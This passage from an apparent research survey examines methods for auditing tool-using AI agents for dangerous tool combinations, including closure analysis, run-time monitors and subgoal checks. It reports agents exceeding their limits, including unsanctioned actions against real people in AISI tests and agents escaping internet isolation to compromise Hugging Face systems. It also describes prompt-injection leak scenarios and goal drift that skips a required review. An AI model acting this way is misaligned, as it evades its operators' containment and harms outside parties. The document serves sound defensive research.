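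Analysing a tool's code catches some effects that would otherwise be missed, but it also raises false alarms. If the user chooses where to save a file, the code alone shows only that the tool could write anywhere. Adam and colleagues tested three situations, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions, but it also blocked one harmless version because it couldn't tell which folder the tool would use. Adding run-time checks inside the tool gave the right answer in all six cases. The results are preliminary because the researchers wrote the situations and supplied the correct policy for each.

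Code analysis also can't show what happens inside a remote web service, and suppliers of commercial tools may not release their code. Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use, are harder to analyse reliably than the Rust code in this test.

A scanner that compares descriptions can produce many warnings based on weak evidence. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) run a security scanner on a library of 163 research skills that they maintain. One of the scanner's rules flags 301 pairs of skills as having complementary descriptions. Kassis and colleagues found that the rule relies on shared function words, which don't show that data can pass between the skills. As maintainers, they have an interest in dismissing the warnings, and they don't report testing the pairs.

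Labels from a language model are another source of error. X-AgentRed uses a model to decide what each tool needs and does, so a wrong answer can add a false edge or remove a real one. In ChainFuzzer, a model discards chains it rates implausible before anyone tests them. The researchers checked only the remaining chains by hand, so they couldn't detect real ones that the model had discarded.

Errors in individual edges add up along a path. If 96.5% of edges are correct, as in ChainFuzzer's sample, and errors are independent, a path through 12 tools has only about a two-thirds chance of having every edge correct. X-AgentRed's paths can be that long, and Jung and colleagues don't report how many of its edges are correct.

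Running the agent can correct some of these mistakes. When one of its paths stops at a tool because a precondition is missing, X-AgentRed adds the precondition to the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps. In one case, it added the login and lookup steps that a database query needed. Of the paths repaired this way, 15.5% then led to harm, and an auditor who stopped at the first failure would have wrongly treated them as safe.

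### A test with known answers

Researchers could settle much of this dispute with a shared set of agents in which they knew every harmful combination. They would give each program the same tools, descriptions and source code, then count its false alarms and missed combinations. The agents would have to be small. An agent with twelve tools would have 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so researchers could examine all 286 by hand and run each many times. Longer combinations would need tools simple enough for researchers to work out every possible effect.

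Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark already has some of the necessary features. Its 360 harmful tasks and 100 of its harmless ones use the same 32 tools, so a program can't score well just by flagging certain tools. Fixed checks compare the files before and after each run and look for marked data arriving at a dummy network address, which avoids disagreements between language-model judges. But the harmful tasks cover only combinations the researchers thought of, and nobody has shown that the 32 tools have no other harmful ones.

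Tests of scanners for single skills show why the shared set should be varied. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), the best detector found 98.4% of malicious skills in one test but did badly when the harm was in the written instructions. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 9,740 skills from 13 sources. Detectors trained on some of the sources flagged too many harmless skills from the others. Existing scanners had fewer false alarms, largely because they missed more malicious skills. A program for finding combinations could also look more accurate than it is if researchers reported only one kind of error or tested it only on familiar examples.

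A set of small agents wouldn't show how many dangerous combinations exist in a marketplace. To estimate that number, researchers would also have to test pairs the program had not flagged. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 92 million pairs in KnotScryer's collection were harmful, there would be about 9,200 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 pairs would probably contain none. Researchers would get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from pairs with risky capabilities and adjusting for the oversampling. Li and colleagues' 1,000 tag-match and graph-only candidates could be a start, if someone checked which of the successful attacks would have done real harm.

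## Whether an audit still holds when the agent chooses its own sequence

KnotScryer's and ChainFuzzer's developers steered agents along paths that their programs had already found. In ordinary use the agent chooses its own path, which may be one no analyst has considered. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behaviour, concludes that static analysis (checking a system before it runs) works only on finite workflow graphs specified in advance and so can't verify plans that an agent generates as it goes. The survey describes such planning as the dominant mode in realistic deployments. If so, an audit made before deployment is worth little for the agents that people actually use.

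### Fixed chains, branches and loops

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems by how much a model controls the order of calls. The office examples below are added for illustration.

| Level | Who decides the order | Possible paths | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because there is only one model call | One | Summarise a pasted email |
| 1 | The developer | One | Read today's mail, summarise it, save the summary |
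| 2 | The model, at fixed decision points in a graph without loops | A finite number, which an analyst can list | Sort each message, then follow the branch for invoices or the branch for meetings |
| 3 | The model, which can call any tool again and revise its plan | No limit, unless the software caps the number of calls | The office agent |

At level 1, a developer can often remove a dangerous flow just by reordering the steps. At level 2, an analyst can in principle trace every path, but ten two-way choices in a row give up to 1,024 paths, and thirty give up to about a billion.

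At level 3, listing paths is hopeless even for a modest agent. With fifteen tools, the numbers are:

| What an analyst might try to list | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of different tools | 15 × 14 | 210 |
| Subsets of the tools | 2¹⁵ | 32,768 |
| Sequences of ten calls, with repeats | 15¹⁰ | About 577 billion |

An analyst who tested one ten-call sequence per second would need about 18,000 years, and allowing an eleventh call would multiply that by fifteen.

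NVIDIA adds that tracing untrusted data becomes "almost intractable" in general at level 3, because the loop can carry it to any later step. It still recommends taint tracing for these systems, which is consistent if the hard part is predicting where the data will go. Marking data as it arrives is much easier, as Fides's single conversation label shows. Where an operator can't trace or clean the data, NVIDIA recommends human approval for every sensitive tool as a last resort.

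In NVIDIA's experience, however, the risk lies mostly in an agent's tools, and a fully autonomous agent may be fairly safe if it has no sensitive ones. NVIDIA therefore doesn't treat autonomy as a measure of danger. Its view favours the auditors, because an operator can examine the tools without knowing the order in which the agent will use them.

### Covering every order at once

Computing the closure, the set of everything an agent can reach from its tools, doesn't require a list of sequences. The agent starts with its tools, which are in the closure. Each call can add something only through a hyperedge whose requirements the agent already has, and if those requirements are in the closure, then by definition the result is too. So no sequence of calls, however long, can take the agent outside the closure.

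The survey's objection therefore applies to programs such as Agentproof, which check a graph of permitted moves, but not to closure. Spera likewise contrasts closure with methods that verify one fixed composition, and presents closure as describing everything a growing set of capabilities can ever reach.

The agent's freedom reduces the audit's precision. An audit of the four office tools reports the leak even though many sequences don't lead to it. Of the 256 possible sequences of four calls, only 24 include both `read_inbox` and `read_contracts` before a `send_email`. The share rises to 62% for sequences of ten calls. These shares don't measure the likelihood of a leak, because real agents don't choose tools at random and most runs in the dangerous order are harmless. For example, the agent may only be emailing a colleague about lunch. The audit may therefore warn the manager about a leak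 that her agent could cause but never does.

A clean result would be more valuable, since it would cover all 577 billion sequences in the fifteen-tool example. But it holds only if the analyst has listed every tool, written a rule for everything each tool can do, and chosen harms that don't depend on order or repetition.

### Adding a shell to the office agent

Suppose the company gives the office agent a fifth tool, `run_shell`, so that it can convert documents on the manager's computer. The tool has one name but can run any command, including ones that read files, download web pages or upload data.

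An analyst who relies on the tool's intended purpose might add one hyperedge, from `run_shell` to "converted documents". If the company has also replaced `send_email` with a tool that only saves drafts, the audit will find no leak, even though the agent could still upload the contract from the shell.

A cautious analyst would add these hyperedges instead:

| Hyperedge | Capabilities required | Capability gained |
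|---|---|---|
| e5 | `run_shell` | outside text |
| e6 | `run_shell` | private data |
| e7 | outside text, private data, `run_shell` | leak |

Now `run_shell` is a minimal unsafe set by itself. Before the company added it, two of the 16 subsets of the office tools were unsafe. With it, 18 of 32 are unsafe, because all 16 subsets that contain the shell join the original two. The audit is correct about the leak, but it gives the same warning for every agent with an unrestricted shell, and removing any of the other tools no longer prevents the leak. Codex has a shell built in, so this case is not unusual. Browsers and code interpreters cause the same problem.

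The company can recover some precision by restricting the shell and auditing the restriction. If the shell runs in a sandbox with no network connection and access only to a copy of one folder, e5 and e7 no longer apply. Provided the sandbox works as described, the audit then covers even shell commands nobody has thought of. The analyst still has to consider whether another tool can email the converted files.

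### When the agent gains something new

A closure also starts from a fixed list, while the agent's abilities may change during the task. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that conventional program analysis can usually assume the program is fixed before it runs. An agent may rewrite its memory, plans, instructions or code in ways that change what it does next.

If the agent can install skills, the audit could include every skill it might install. An agent free to install anything in KnotScryer's collection, for example, could assemble any of the 612 chains that the program flagged. An audit that covers all of them would be of little help to a user who installs only five skills.

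Credentials are harder to anticipate. A file in the contract folder might contain the login for a supplier's ordering website. An agent with a browser could use that login to place orders, even without having been given an ordering tool. The analyst can add that route only if they know, or assume, that the folder contains logins.

Sessions that are safe individually can be unsafe together if they share memory. On Monday, the office agent has `read_inbox` but not `read_contracts`, and saves a note that Northgate's contract should go to the stranger's address. On Tuesday, it has `read_contracts` and `send_email` but not `read_inbox`, reads the note, and sends the contract. Neither session contains the minimal unsafe set. This is the same problem as two safe agents that share results, and an analyst can handle it by auditing all sessions with access to the memory together, as if they were one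 agent. Meta's Rule of Two counts an agent's properties within a session, so a developer who applies it would have to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input whenever an outsider could have influenced them.

### What a tool's name leaves out

A graph with one node for `send_email` treats a message to the manager's colleague and a message to a stranger as the same action. The analyst can split the node into one for company addresses and one for outside addresses. The analyst can treat numbers similarly, and Barke and Murali suggest requiring a refund to be above zero and no more than the order's total. If the software enforces that limit, the analyst can rely on it in the audit whatever amount the agent chooses.

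The text of a message is much harder to divide into classes. An email about lunch and an email that paraphrases Northgate's prices may have the same recipient, length and format. In an example from Barke and Murali, an analyst defines only two events, reading email and sending email. An agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a reply, and the check passes because leaking a password isn't a defined event. They suggest that, by default, the agent be allowed to do only what someone has explicitly permitted. That would flag the leak if it were a separate action, but it wouldn't stop the agent from typing the password into a permitted reply.

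Closure also doesn't account for repetition, but other checks made in advance can. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents an analysis that looks for loops in which an agent can keep taking costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit. Once a limit exists, an auditor can calculate the maximum loss. If each refund is at most £90 and the software allows five refunds per task, the agent can't pay out more than £450 per task. Detecting harm that depends on the order of actions still requires a model with states.

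### Checking a change of goal

An agent with a fixed list of tools may still change its goal. It might divide the user's request into subgoals, then drop or replace one when something goes wrong. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose checking each change before the agent acts on it.

The main example is an agent that diagnoses a failed software release. It is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review and direct live traffic. The one forbidden result is live traffic reaching an unreviewed version. Two runs start identically and have the same permitted tools.

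| Stage | Safe run | Drifted run |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Select the unreviewed version | Select the unreviewed version |
| Change of plan | Add a review as a subgoal | Drop the review and count the task as finished when "production responds" |
| Next action | Record the review | Direct live traffic to the unreviewed version |
| Last action | Direct live traffic to the reviewed version | None |

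A list of permitted actions allows both runs, since it contains every action in each. A closure can't distinguish them either, because both agents start with the same capabilities. The runs differ in their goals, and the new goal no longer includes the review.

Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, a person first approves a contract in a structured form. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, its outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing. When the agent proposes a subgoal, it must also list the sequences it might follow. A separate checker accepts the proposal only if

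K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

Here K_new is the set of sequences possible under the new subgoal, K_parent is the set still open under the current goal, L is the set the contract permits, and t is what the agent has done so far. The set t⁻¹L contains every continuation that L still allows after t. A new subgoal may therefore narrow the agent's options but never widen them.

The checker also rejects any sequence that passes through a forbidden state or uses extra resources. The agent can't drop an obligation without evidence of having met it, and finishing the subgoal must still satisfy the condition for finishing its parent. An approval expires if the policy or the relevant facts change, and the software checks each action again just before it takes effect. In the drifted run, the contract doesn't permit traffic to follow the selection without a review, so the checker rejects the new goal before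 the agent can redirect any traffic.

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases, each with a harmless run and a drifted one. Every method in the table let all 48 harmless runs finish.

| Method | Drifted runs that reached a forbidden state | Drifted runs neither stopped nor detected |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Check of the final state | 33 of 48, detected afterwards | 11 of 48 |
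| Check of past and planned actions | 0 of 48 | 11 of 48 |
| Full subgoal check | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The check of past and planned actions missed five runs that widened the agent's resources, five that relied on an outdated approval, and one that joined subtasks without the required evidence. The full check stopped 38 of the 48 drifted runs when the agent proposed the new goal, before it had taken any protected action. A decision on a new goal typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

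A perfect score on cases written by the checker's designers shows that the program follows its rule, but not how often real agents drift or whether they could describe their plans in the required form. The tests used no language model. Half of the templates borrow a task outline from a public benchmark, but Zhu and Wang wrote the goal changes themselves, and the 48 templates reduce to 25 distinct structures.

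The scheme also limits an agent's freedom to choose its own sequence. The program accepts at most 256 complete sequences for a goal. If each of fifteen tools counts as one action, there are 225 possible sequences of two calls, which is within the limit, but 3,375 sequences of three. Two parallel subtasks of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and two of six steps each in 924. The program blocks anything over the limit, so the agent has to commit to a narrow plan and ask again when the plan changes. Zhu and Wang say that larger systems would need methods that avoid listing every sequence.

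For the purchasing manager, the contract might allow replies to meeting requests but no attachments. The checker would then reject a new subgoal to send Northgate whatever it asks for. It would also reject finding an old invoice for a genuine supplier until she approved a broader contract. The scheme doesn't cover how her request is translated into a contract, or any actions that bypass the program's control point, such as uploads from an unrestricted shell.

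What Zhu and Wang call run-time authorisation is mostly a small audit made in advance. The checker examines every sequence in a short plan before the agent starts it, and again whenever the plan changes. The limit the survey places on static analysis therefore applies to a single audit made before deployment. Software can also analyse plans generated during a task by repeating the audit for each new plan, at least when the plans are short and precise enough to check.

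### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents show agents going beyond their tasks outside such constructed examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access to the open internet in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the same month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in OpenAI's evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

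In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the first an authority failure, because the agents misused access they already had, and the second a containment failure, because the agents gained access by defeating security controls. This difference affects what an audit could have found.

A graph drawn before AISI's tests could have contained the general path. AISI had deliberately granted internet access, so the analyst needed only an edge from that access to "acts on outsiders". But the same edge would have flagged all 122 runs, including the 112 without an unsanctioned action. AISI had also already judged that open access carried some risk but was acceptable with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Finding the path again would have helped only if it had prompted someone to reconsider.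 A new model can make an old path more dangerous even if the tools stay the same, so a change of model is a reason to review which findings an operator tolerates.

For the OpenAI incident, a graph based on the intended configuration would have contained no route from the agents to the internet, and so none to Hugging Face. An analyst could have added an edge for a possible unknown flaw in every shared service. Those edges would have roughly covered the breach, but they would also have made almost every connected system appear reachable. A graph of permitted actions isn't meant to cover agents that break through the permission system. An attack graph of the surrounding network would fit better, but it would also miss the breach if it left out the flaws the agents found.

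Both incidents happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. They show that agents can find such paths without being told to, but not how often a deployed assistant would. They also don't support run-time checking as it stood, because AISI's general security monitoring noticed the activity after the fact. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

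### Auditing before and during the task

Barke and Murali propose combining analysis before deployment with monitoring during the task. In their example, a shop's agent issues refunds. Before deployment, an analyser looks for any route by which the agent could reach `issue_refund` without evidence that the customer has returned the item. A warning means the configuration permits such a refund, not that the agent has made one. During the task, a monitor records the facts established so far and the obligations still outstanding. The agent looks up an order, learns that the customer hasn't shipped the item back, and requests a refund anyway. The monitor blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

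Xavier and colleagues give another reason to combine checks before deployment with checks at run time. A run-time tool detects a fault only when the agent takes the faulty path, so a missing approval step on a rarely used branch could go undetected for months. Agentproof can detect the missing step before deployment, but it doesn't check what the agent writes.

Run-time analysis also depends on how someone chose in advance to describe events. Barke and Murali describe a rule that forbids an agent from acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. A parent agent acquires the resource and then hands the work to a second agent, which also acquires the resource. The same run obeys the rule if the log records the parent's release before the second agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the second agent finishes. A monitor that has seen every event can therefore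 still give a wrong verdict if the events are described in the wrong way.

Repeating the audit whenever the tools change would deal with many of the gaps. The calculation takes little computation, because one closure still covers every subset of tools even when a sixteenth tool doubles their number to 65,536. Most of the work is finding out what the new tool can do.

The second audit must also take account of what the agent has already done. Suppose the office agent starts with `read_inbox`, `read_contracts` and `calendar`, and has read both the stranger's message and the Northgate contract. The company then replaces `read_contracts` with `send_email`. Neither set of tools contains the minimal unsafe set, so an audit of the tools alone would pass both times. But the contract is still in the agent's prompt. The new audit should start from the current tools and everything the agent has gained:

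cl({`read_inbox`, `calendar`, `send_email`} ∪ {outside text, private data})

This closure includes the leak. The company could either keep `send_email` switched off for the rest of the task or start a new session with an empty prompt and no shared memory.

An operator could apply the expiry rule from Zhu and Wang's approvals to audits, so that an audit lapses whenever someone changes the tools, credentials, permissions or shared memory. This works for changes that the software can detect. But an agent that writes a script in an unrestricted shell has in effect made itself a new tool without changing the official tool list. For such agents, re-auditing adds little unless the operator also restricts the shell.

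Recorded trajectories can help correct the graph. Barke and Murali suggest using repeated failures to propose new rules, which people would review before adopting. Operators can also use harmless runs to find missing edges before anyone gets hurt. If data passes between two tools that have no edge between them, the graph is incomplete, even if the agent only copied a meeting time.

### Comparing filed audits with later harm

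The direct test would be to file a dated audit before deploying an agent and later compare the audit with every harmful trajectory. Independent reviewers could sort the results as follows.

| What the reviewers find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The audit listed the path | The agent's free choice did not defeat the audit |
| The audit included the tools but lacked an edge | The descriptions or rules were incomplete |
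| The agent gained a tool, credential or memory after the filing | A second audit might have found the path |
| The harm depended on order, repetition or the text of a call | Closure was the wrong method for this harm |

The share of harmful trajectories in the first row would be an estimate of the audit's coverage. If the audit had listed the path in all 60 independent cases that reviewers examined, they could be 95% confident that its coverage was above 95%.

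A vague audit would do well on this measure, because a warning that an agent with a shell can do anything covers nearly every path. Reviewers should also count how many harmless trajectories follow a listed path, and compare the audit with a simple rule such as Willison's lethal trifecta. The audit is worth the extra work only if it flags fewer harmless trajectories than the rule or catches more harmful ones.

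If operators remove the dangerous combinations an audit finds, the remaining harm will come mostly from what it missed, so its coverage will look worse than it was. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the tools unchanged on test agents that can't reach real people or systems.

None of the studies discussed here tests coverage by taking harm that arose during an agent's own work and checking whether anyone had predicted it. The tests of KnotScryer and ChainFuzzer start from a predicted path and check whether an agent can follow it.

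A first attempt would take less work if it used existing recordings. These mostly lack the approvals and times that Kekatos and colleagues needed for their rules, but a test of coverage requires only the tools, what they do and the harmful sequences. Analysts who had never seen the attacks could draw graphs from the tool lists, and reviewers could count how many of STAC's 483 chains the graphs contained. Because researchers designed those chains, the count would test only whether an audit can anticipate attacks designed by other people, not harmful sequences that an agent produces by itself.
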